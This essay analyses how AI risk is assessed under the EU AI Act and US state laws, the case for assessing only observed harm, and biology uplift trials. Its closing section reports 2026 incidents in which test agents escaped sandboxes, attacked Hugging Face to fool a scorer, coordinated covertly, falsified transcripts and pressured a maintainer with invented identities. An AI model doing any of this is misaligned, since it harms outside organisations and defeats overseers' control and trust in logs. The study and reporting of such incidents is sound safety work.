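N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training text. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold of 10^25. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would put it just above. If one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10,000 chips take about 29 days to reach 10^25.

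Lawmakers had good reasons to choose computation as a measure. More of it has generally produced more capable models, and companies can count it without agreeing on which abilities matter. The count also avoids the problems of elicitation, because it doesn't depend on how well testers prompt a model or whether the model recognises a test. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, so the duty can begin before there is a finished model to test.

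Training computation is a rough measure of capability. Two developers can use the same amount and get models of quite different ability, which is one reason Ruan and colleagues predicted performance better from benchmark results than from computation. Methods applied after the main training widen the gap. Most of those Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would. A model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations could therefore do as well on some tasks as one trained with 2 × 10^25, yet only the second would exceed the EU's threshold. The threshold also does not count the computation a model uses while it answers.

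A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. As the best models improve, a model trained with just over 10^25 operations falls further behind them, although the Act's definition refers to the most advanced models. To correct these errors, the Act lets a developer argue that its model doesn't present systemic risks despite exceeding the threshold, and lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold itself. Compute works reasonably well for deciding which models deserve a close look, but it can't show what they can do, so the Act also requires their developers to evaluate them.

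### What the Code of Practice asks of developers

The Act states those duties briefly. Developers have to test the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice describes the duties in more detail for companies that sign it. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to show in another way that it meets the Act's duties.

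The Code requires testers to be as skilled as likely misusers and to guard against models that underperform on purpose. METR (2025) wrote a sample framework to help companies comply, with separate parts on testing teams' qualifications, the resources they need and how to run rigorous tests. A developer would struggle to show that an afternoon of testing by two employees met such a standard.

Signatories to the Code define tiers of risk and decide which they will accept. They must leave a safety margin for errors in the assessment and for safeguards that may work less well than expected. OpenAI's example of a margin is its practice of treating a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule that out. The Code doesn't set the size of the margin, so another company could defend a smaller one.

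The Code also requires each signatory to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. The insurer has no such estimate for its own agent, but it could write one in a sentence, such as "We expect to let the agent approve payments above $5,000 by next March."

Signatories always have to assess four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, CBRN weapons and harmful manipulation. OpenAI describes its work on manipulation as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may address it better than testing beforehand. A developer that acts early on other capabilities can therefore still rely mainly on observed behaviour where it lacks a good test.

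### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took a lighter approach. According to CIO Dive, it requires model builders to disclose how they manage risk. Large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they set and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but the law doesn't specify the thresholds.

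The original version of New York's RAISE Act would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments removed the ban and brought the law, which takes effect in January 2027, close to California's.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Presumption above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Much as in California |
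| Developers with the fullest duties | Any developer of a covered model | Those with annual revenue above $500 million | Much as in California |
| Main duty | Evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Time to report a serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |

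Illinois' SB 315 is also aimed at developers of frontier models rather than the companies that use them.

Under California's law, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a large developer breaks its own published framework. This gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary. But a developer can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change. The EU AI Act goes further by requiring developers to reduce the risks regardless of what they have promised in their own policies.

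Legal definitions also affect what developers look for. OpenAI published its governance framework in May 2026 as a companion to its older, voluntary policy, which OpenAI (2026) still calls the foundation of its approach. The older policy starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To meet the laws, the company had to consider much smaller disasters, so the governance framework covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

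### Duties that follow the use

The AI Act's second set of duties, for "high-risk" systems, depends mostly on what a system is used for. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring, and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. A simple statistical formula that sets health insurance premiums can therefore count as high-risk, while a far more capable agent that pays motor insurance claims probably doesn't.

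If the insurer also used AI to price health policies, it would have duties as a deployer, but none would require it to find out what else the underlying model can do. Once these duties apply, the insurer would have to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before using the system, follow the supplier's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months.

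The duty to investigate capabilities therefore falls on the few companies that train the largest models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a deployer that retrains a model takes on some of this duty, but normally only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. An insurer that trains a model further on its own letters would use a tiny fraction of that.

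This division makes sense for help with weapons. The developer can test a model once, with experts and a version that doesn't refuse, and thousands of insurers would gain nothing by repeating the work. But each deployer then inherits the developer's conclusion, along with the choice of threats behind it. Only part of the evidence reaches the insurer:

| Information | What reaches the insurer |
|---|---|
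| The developer's safety framework | All of the published version |
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | What the developer puts in the system card |
| The full safety report under the Code | At most a public summary |
| Documentation of the model's capabilities and limits | The Act directs it to companies that build products on the model, so the insurer may have to ask its supplier |
| Tests with the insurer's files, harness and payment system | Nothing, unless the insurer or its supplier runs them |

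The developer's thresholds also leave out nearly everything in the insurer's register. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers an AI system that acts with little human oversight and does what would be theft if a person did it, but only if the damage exceeds $1 billion, which is 200 times the loss in the weekend fraud. OpenAI's condition that a harm be new would also exclude the fraud, since people were splitting payments long before 2021. A model can be below every threshold and still be able to get around the $5,000 approval limit.

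The safeguards do affect the insurer in full. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards may stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), ChatGPT users may be able to review a flagged action, but the task stops if a company is running the model through OpenAI's programming interface, as the insurer's supplier probably would. The agent could halt after making two of the three payments on a claim. The insurer should plan for this, because a handler who restarts the task from the beginning may pay the claimant twice.

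System cards can contain results that are closer to the insurer's needs than the headline rating. In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT agent resisted 67% of attacks in which hidden instructions told it to fetch sensitive data and send it out. That figure excludes OpenAI's other defences, but it is a useful warning for anyone who gives an agent email and claims files. The agent also correctly refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, 89% of the time. This result is harder to use, because the insurer needs an agent that makes payments, and its supplier has to remove or work around the refusal that OpenAI tested.

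## The case for assessing only observed harm, and the replies

OpenAI restricted its own work on Astra before it knew what the model could do, and the EU can place duties on a developer because of how much computation it used. Critics think such companies and governments are acting on guesses, and would do more good by addressing failures people can already document. Some critics object only to putting numbers on unseen disasters, and few would want an insurer to wait for a theft before limiting payments.

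### Probabilities without a basis

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that the three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic (induction, deduction and personal judgement) all fail for estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction.

Estimates of the probability that AI will cause extinction rest on judgement, because neither induction nor deduction can supply them. Narayanan and Kapoor call these estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". Induction needs a reference class of similar cases, such as the similar drivers whose accidents a car insurer uses to price a policy. Extinction caused by AI has no reference class, since animal extinctions and the industrial revolution resemble it too little. Deduction needs a model of the world that both sides trust. Astronomers have one for asteroids, because they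 can use thousands of small impacts to work out how often large ones occur, but nobody has an equivalent theory of technological progress and government.

Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI do vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 contest, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The middle half of the experts' estimates still ranged from 0.25% to 12% after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

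A good track record might show whom to believe, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it can't for very rare events. They imagine a perfect forecaster and a second one who is identical except that she never gives a probability below ε, here 1%. The two differ on only about a fraction ε of events. Under a standard scoring rule based on logarithms, the second forecaster loses roughly ε on each of those events, so her average score is worse by about:

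ε × ε = ε² = 0.0001

Individual scores have a variance of about 0.1, so chance shifts an average over N forecasts by about √(0.1/N). Getting that shift well below 0.0001 takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or 100 million. With the Brier score, another common scoring rule, it takes about a trillion.

Those totals apply when someone averages over all of a forecaster's predictions, likely and unlikely together. Checking only the unlikely ones can expose a large error much sooner. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen, and by the rule of three an observer can reject 1% with 95% confidence. The argument therefore depends mostly on the lack of a reference class, since nobody has 300 resolved forecasts of AI catastrophes, and skill at predicting elections may not carry over to them.

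Narayanan and Kapoor describe that lack as a matter of degree, which limits the scope of their argument. They direct it at public policy on extinction, accept that forecasts may help private companies, and support forecasting AI's performance on benchmarks. The insurer's weekend fraud is much closer to a car accident than to extinction. The team's estimate of a 20% chance that its agent can carry out the fraud is poor, but it comes from tests of comparable agents, which a critic can inspect.

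A reader replied beneath the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI is unnecessary. This is a sound objection to treating an unknown probability as zero, but it doesn't estimate the risk or show that a restriction would do more good than harm. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom, and prefer policies that help across a wide range of possible risks. The insurer doesn't face that burden, because it restricts only its own software.

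*Big bang, low bar* (2024), a reply to critics who want to set extinction risk aside, takes its title from another answer, which is that people should pay attention to larger possible disasters even when they are less likely. Insurers already apply this principle when they buy cover against a once-in-a-century storm. Without a limit, though, it would justify any expense to prevent any disaster that someone describes as large enough. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God.

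A decision-maker can avoid the trap by comparing the probability of harm with the cost of a particular precaution, as the insurer did with its weekend limit. A government considering a ban on new models would need a far better estimate than the insurer's, because both the cost of the ban and the harm it would prevent are uncertain.

### From a capability to a harm

Narayanan and Kapoor's second argument would hold even if assessors could measure every capability perfectly. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. Such a technology can transform society, but it takes decades to spread, and people can control it as it spreads.

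Whether an ability does harm depends on how somebody uses it, and the model often has no information about that use. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an attacker who collects personal details from social media, picks an employee, sends a convincing email and uses the password the employee sends back. A marketing department might ask the model for the same email. Training the model to refuse would either block honest work or fail to stop the attacker, so they want the main defences at the point of attack, in email filters, browsers and staff training. For biological weapons, they would concentrate on screening purchases of dangerous materials.

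They also expect companies to give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal. Its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone gave such a system control over something important.

For this reason they class catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI causes disaster by acting against its developers' or users' intentions, as a speculative risk. By this they mean a risk that may turn out to be zero and that research could settle. For example, when astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, it was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the question. The split payment is also speculative by this definition, since the insurer doesn't know whether its agent can do it at all.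 But that is a reason to run the test, because more measurement can resolve a speculative risk.

Some engineers make a related proposal, which is to tie assessments to a particular use. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Heidy Khlaaf borrows the operational design domain from self-driving cars. This is a written description of the conditions a system is meant to work in, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. The insurer's version might cover motor claims under $5,000, in English, with attachments of no more than ten pages. The team can then look for hazards within those conditions instead of trying to assess everything a general-purpose model might do. The method is good as long as something enforces the boundary. A fraudster can send an eleventh page, and an agent with a payment tool can act outside the description unless ordinary software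 stops it.

A further essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, on how governments manage AI risk, recommends starting from the harm and asking which people, rules and machines produce it together. Current frameworks instead tend to start with a model's possible ability, then look for ways it could cause harm, and then propose controls on the model. After Hurricane Katrina, for example, the authorities concentrated on the broken levee and built a $14.5 billion flood control system. That could not repair the weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure that had also contributed to the deaths of nearly 1,400 people.

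An insurer that starts from the harm can still consider harms it has not yet seen. The team could begin with "$5 million leaves the company over a weekend" and work backwards through the approval rule, the empty office and the unfiltered attachments. It would then find the weekend fraud without first proving anything about the model. The same essay points out that car makers have to allow for "ordinary abuse", meaning foreseeable misuse even where the contract forbids it, and that AI developers failed to foresee how very long conversations would weaken a chatbot's safety training.

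The argument from slow adoption is weak where crime is concerned, because criminals can adopt AI quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, where they answer the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson agreed with them about jobs but thought AI's dangers abnormal, because new abilities emerge that even the developers did not expect. They reply that their argument from slow adoption was only about the economy. Their argument about misuse concerns the balance between attackers and defenders, and whether society invests in defence. Software that automatically finds security flaws has outperformed unaided people for years, and it became mainly a defensive tool because defenders had it too. They concede that teenagers could bring down major websites for a time in the early internet, and that schools,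 hospitals and power grids are at real risk now.

*AI is not normal technology* makes a different objection, that a technology whose effects arrive gradually at first may still turn out to be unlike earlier ones. This is logically correct, but it gives no reason to expect a break from the gradual pattern at any particular time. A more practical difficulty is that the paperclip robot's owners learn from small failures only if the robot behaves the same way in small jobs as in large ones, and the experiments on evaluation awareness show that some models don't. Harm can also occur before deployment, as it did when OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

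Defenders also need advance warning. The insurer thought of its weekend limit only after someone had described how an agent could get around the approval rule. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves accept that good pre-release testing could give defenders more time to prepare. The capability argument therefore shows that a test score should not be read as a forecast of damage, but there is still good reason to run the test.

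### Systems that do not work

Some critics think talk of capability gives AI too much credit. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar, Horowitz and Selbst (2022) observe that debates about AI ethics and policy usually assume a system does what its maker claims, and they collect cases in which it did not. Some systems were given an impossible task, such as judging criminality from a face. Others had design faults, broke down in untested conditions, or came with false claims about what they could do. People lost benefits, jobs or medical care because a product failed at its ordinary purpose.

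*AI as Normal Technology* describes a hospital tool that shows how this can happen to a careful buyer. Epic, a medical software company, sold a program that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do after they suspect sepsis. In old records the prescription pointed to the diagnosis, but patients whom nobody had yet diagnosed had no prescription for the program to detect.

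The insurer's fraud score could have the same fault. If it was trained on a field that investigators fill in only once they suspect a claimant, it will do very well on last year's claims and badly on new ones. A team that spent its time on whether someone could turn the score against the company might never discover that it doesn't work. Raji and colleagues are right that the team should first ask whether the score works. Checking takes little work, because the team can compare the score's predictions with what investigators later found.

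Their argument does not show that a faulty system is harmless. Bengio and colleagues describe current AI as "jagged" because it can do some hard tasks while failing at easier ones, so an agent that gets 4% of its summaries wrong may still be able to split a payment. Reliability also matters less to an attacker than to an employer. An employer would not keep a claims agent that succeeded on 2% of its claims, but a fraudster who can keep trying may need only one success.

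Raji and colleagues wrote before ChatGPT, and models have since become far more capable. But a more capable model would not have prevented Epic's mistake, which was in how the company checked its product. The useful rule from their work is that nobody should assume a system has a capability, whether useful or dangerous, without good evidence. For example, nobody should assume that the agent can read handwriting because the vendor advertises it, or that it can empty the bank account because an AI does so in a science-fiction story.

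### When the worry went too far

Critics can point to cases where people expected more danger from a model than anyone later found. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but published only a small version. It said people might use the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, when it reported seeing no strong evidence of misuse so far.

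GPT-2 was weak by later standards, and the fear of its misuse looks exaggerated. But the episode is an imperfect test of that fear, because the delay kept the full model from potential misusers for nine months and because machine-generated text is hard to identify. The kind of harm OpenAI described did occur with better models. Bengio and colleagues call the use of AI content for scams and fraud well documented, although they find little systematic data on how common it is. OpenAI was right about the kind of harm but expected it from too early a model. It could easily reverse the mistake of withholding GPT-2 by releasing the full model.

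Biology provides a much better test because researchers have run an experiment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who graded their samples did not know who had used AI.

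| Result | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Success rate experts and superforecasters had predicted for the core tasks | 27% | 12% |

The AI group did no better on the main measure. The forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate, and had expected novices without AI to do about twice as well as they actually did. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often gave wrong answers on the task that required analysing genetic sequences, and participants became less convinced over the weeks that AI was helping them.

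However, the main comparison could not have revealed much, because there were only nine successes. Hong and colleagues calculate that this gave them about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. After the trial, they therefore combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also had more people at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. AI probably helped a little, and it is unlikely to have multiplied the success rate by much more than 2.6 on average.

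One of the models in the trial was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released under stricter safeguards as a precaution. The result suggests that the model was a modest help to the average novice. It doesn't settle whether Anthropic was wrong to take the precaution, because the interval includes an effect that a cautious company might not accept. A trial of seventy-seven volunteers, most of them undergraduates, also provides little evidence about the rare person with unusual skill and bad intentions.

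The trial is also dated, since it ended in August 2025 and considerably stronger models have followed. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be appropriate for estimating worst-case risk, or what happens once someone builds better tools around the models. An assessor in late 2026 can use the trial as evidence about the gap between performance on benchmarks and in the laboratory, but shouldn't enter 1.4 in a risk register as the effect of a current model.

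A second experiment, with models from the same period, found a large effect on biology problems that can be solved on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices such problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four question sets that experts had attempted. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best out of them. The sample was small, and participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected their effort.

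The experiments suggest that manual and visual skills were the bottleneck in the laboratory. That should reassure people who worry about novices doing laboratory work more than it reassures the insurer, because fraud through email and a payment system happens entirely on computers, where Zhang and colleagues found AI most useful.

### Attention and present victims

Another objection, which would stand even if every estimate of future risk were sound, is that concern about future harm draws attention away from present harm. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell, who had written the 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* about the drawbacks of large language models, replied in a statement that the letter dwelt on hypothetical dangers and ignored harm that companies were already doing,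 such as exploiting workers, taking data without consent and concentrating power in few hands. *Nature* made a similar complaint that year in an editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes. Its headline was a call to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday "when AI poses risks today".

Part of the case for assessing only observed harm is the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. A control group read no headlines, and the other participants each read five, with opening paragraphs, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms or its benefits. Everyone then rated various outcomes, including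 immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. If the claim is right, those who read about extinction should have rated these harms lower than the control group did.

They mostly did not. The table shows how much people's ratings of immediate harms changed after they read about extinction. The P values are corrected for testing many hypotheses at once, and a value below 0.05 is the usual standard for a result that chance alone would rarely produce.

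| Rating of immediate harms | First measured | Repeated in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (P below 0.01) | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Their impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

Only one result, a drop of 0.42 in perceived impact, favours the critics. It narrowly missed statistical significance, and it disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement with 4,800 new participants. As intended, the headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. People in every group still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

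The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public less worried about other harms. But Stochastic Parrots was more concerned with money, legislation and the attention of powerful people, none of which Hoes and Gilardi measured. People can become more worried about observed and possible harms at the same time, but time or money spent assessing one can't be spent on the other. If the insurer's two analysts have 20 days to assess the claims agent and spend 15 of them writing scenarios, only five remain to check whether it underpays claimants with foreign names.

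So the charge of distraction can be true of an organisation even if it is false of newspaper readers, and each organisation has to look at how it divides its time. The 50 companies whose filings the Maastricht researchers read by hand showed little sign of this distraction, since none disclosed that its AI might have dangerous capabilities. The critics would have a much stronger case at a laboratory that employs a large team on catastrophic risk and one person on discrimination.

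### The cost of waiting for evidence

Everyone in this dispute wants decisions to rest on evidence, but it is hard to know what to do before that evidence is available. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

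In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that requiring strong evidence of harm before acting rewards AI companies for not looking for it, because the companies hold much of the relevant information and decide what to publish. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades asking for more research while the harm from their products continued. Casper and colleagues propose starting with regulation that produces information, such as requiring developers to register and document their models, report incidents, and let outsiders examine the models.

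This answers the critics only in part, because a history of suppressed evidence about cigarettes doesn't show that there is evidence of harm to suppress about a given model. But a rule that produces information is worth having whichever side is right, and the two sides nearly agree on this. *AI as Normal Technology* also calls for transparency from developers, reports of adverse events, protection for whistleblowers and policies designed to gather evidence. It treats reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right.

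They part over what should happen in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor want resilience, which means preparing to limit damage whatever its cause, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they contrast it with "the false comfort of prediction". They are wary of restrictions on who may build or release models. Kapoor and Narayanan count a government measure as more extraordinary, and so in need of more justification, the more of these features it has:

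- It responds to anticipated harm when nobody has yet demonstrated any.
- It restricts people who would not be directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses the normal process of making law.

A licence that every developer had to obtain under an emergency order would have all of these features. The insurer's weekend limit has only the first, and the company can remove it in an afternoon. Precautions that are cheap, reversible and borne by the organisation that takes them need much less evidence than those that bind everyone for years. Resilience also requires acting before harm occurs. A hospital that rehearses for a cyberattack, or an insurer that caps its payments, is planning for more than the failures it has already had.

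Cases are hardest when a small precaution isn't enough and a mistake can't be undone. For example, a developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so holding a model back gains little time, and the priority should be to use that time well. Their opponents would say that a few months can matter a great deal to whoever has to fix the flaws. Both claims depend on how fast defenders can work, which researchers could measure but mostly haven't.

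### Separate assessments for bias and catastrophe

Some people would settle the argument over attention by dividing the work. The first *International AI Safety Report*, in 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The second, in 2026, omits them to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capability. Bengio and colleagues intend it to complement other assessments, including the work of a United Nations scientific panel. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay on harms recommends dividing the work by organisation, with companies that deploy AI assessing their own uses rather than systemic risks.

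The case for separating the two subjects is mainly practical, because they need different methods. To look for bias, the insurer compares outcomes between groups. If the agent approves 90% of 2,000 claims from one group and 86% of 2,000 similar claims from another, the gap is 4 percentage points, give or take 2, and the team can investigate its cause. Comparing outcomes won't reveal a fraud that hasn't happened, so for that the team has to write scenarios and try to get the agent to show the ability. The two subjects also need different specialists, since someone who knows discrimination law may know nothing about hidden instructions.

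Dividing the subjects between reports also creates a risk that no other report will cover what a prominent one leaves out. Readers of the 2026 edition have to trust that the United Nations panel will cover discrimination as thoroughly. Gilardi, speaking to the University of Zurich about his experiments, said that public debate should not be "either-or", and separate reports meet that standard only if someone funds both.

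Whether a harm is bias or catastrophe is also a separate question from whether anyone has observed it. Bias can go unseen for the same reasons as any other behaviour. If the insurer has tested its agent only on claims written in English, it doesn't know how the agent treats a claimant who writes in Polish, even if the agent's record in English is clean. The analyst who checks for discrimination therefore has to ask what nobody has looked at yet, just as the fraud investigator does.

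## What incidents with AI agents show about each approach

In 2026, AI agents got into computer systems that their testers had not meant them to access, and both sides of the dispute over unobserved capabilities can cite these incidents as evidence. Four of the incidents have enough public detail to compare what people knew about the system's capability beforehand, how it had behaved, which safeguard failed, and which kind of assessment would have flagged the danger. All four happened during tests, where the agents ran without some of the safeguards that customers' versions have.

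### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and use software flaws. It kept the agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to have no internet access. It also turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work, to measure the most the models could do. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got out through an internal server that supplied them with software, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

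Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents did. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If that means at least 20,000, no more than about 6% used the board. Because there was so much material, the researchers left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

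Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could fool it. In their written reasoning, the agents assumed that the scorer would check how they had reached each answer. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, so an assessor who knew exactly how the test awarded points would still not have expected the attack.

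How much OpenAI knew about the agents' capability depends on the date. On 8 May, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that relied on online files it couldn't reach. It tried to break out through the software server and failed. Within days, other agents were leaving notes for one another on that server, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around then. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. By then, agents had taken administrator control of the server, which stopped working on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, closed the routes it had found and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, but agents began using another flaw the next day.

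By 7 July, OpenAI had already seen its agents find an unknown flaw, take over a server and reach the internet. A failure catalogue that included the company's own previous two months would have flagged the danger. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not yet understand that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. Before May, OpenAI had no such failure to record, so only an assessment of what the agents might be able to do could have raised the possibility of one.

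An outsider could not have compiled that catalogue. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers. When moderators began deleting pages in June, an agent posted a workaround for the others, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI acknowledged in September that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. Anyone relying on published failures in early July would not have known about the wiki or the software server.

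Agents may also interfere with the record. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says the attempts it observed did not affect the logs its graders and monitors use. An assessment based on observed behaviour needs logs that the agent can't reach.

Several safeguards failed at once. An ordinary access review would probably have flagged that many of the agents shared one login for the software server, but it could not have listed the server's flaws, because nobody knew about them.

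The type of task mattered too. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. When the insurer designs its own tests, it could include claims that the agent can't settle within the rules, for example because the only manager who can approve them is on holiday. Those claims may be the most likely to lead the agent to split a payment.

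### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six runs, a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, and three organisations were affected. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company had left the connection open, and neither had noticed.

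The capability was already clear, since the models used basic, well-known methods and Anthropic had tested Mythos 5, one of the three models involved, on the much harder task of finding new flaws. The relevant record had existed since April, but nobody had read it. A reviewer who picked 1,000 of the runs at random would have had a 4% chance of including at least one of the six. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins either.

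Someone could have found the fault by trying to open an outside web page from the test machine. Of the four incidents, this one best supports the view that the problem was loose permissions and weak isolation rather than an unforeseen capability. Anthropic calls the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' alignment.

That is a convenient conclusion for a company that sells the models, and some of Anthropic's own evidence complicates it. Its three models behaved differently once there were signs that a target was real:

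- Opus 4.7 noted in its reasoning that it had reached a real company's systems, and in all four of its runs it carried on. It got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Mythos 5 noted that publishing its malicious software would be wrong if the internet were real. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The software ran on 15 real systems.
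- An internal research model broke into one company's application, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

An access review could have prevented all of these incidents, but it would not have shown which model would stop when it saw evidence that its target was real. To learn that, testers would have to put each model in a properly closed environment, plant such evidence and count how often the model continued. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions about the models from three uncontrolled incidents.

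### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cyber challenge with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed further cases on the same day.

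| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence that the other models are safe because, by the rule of three, the true rate could still be almost 7%. That bound also assumes independent runs, and these were not fully independent because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

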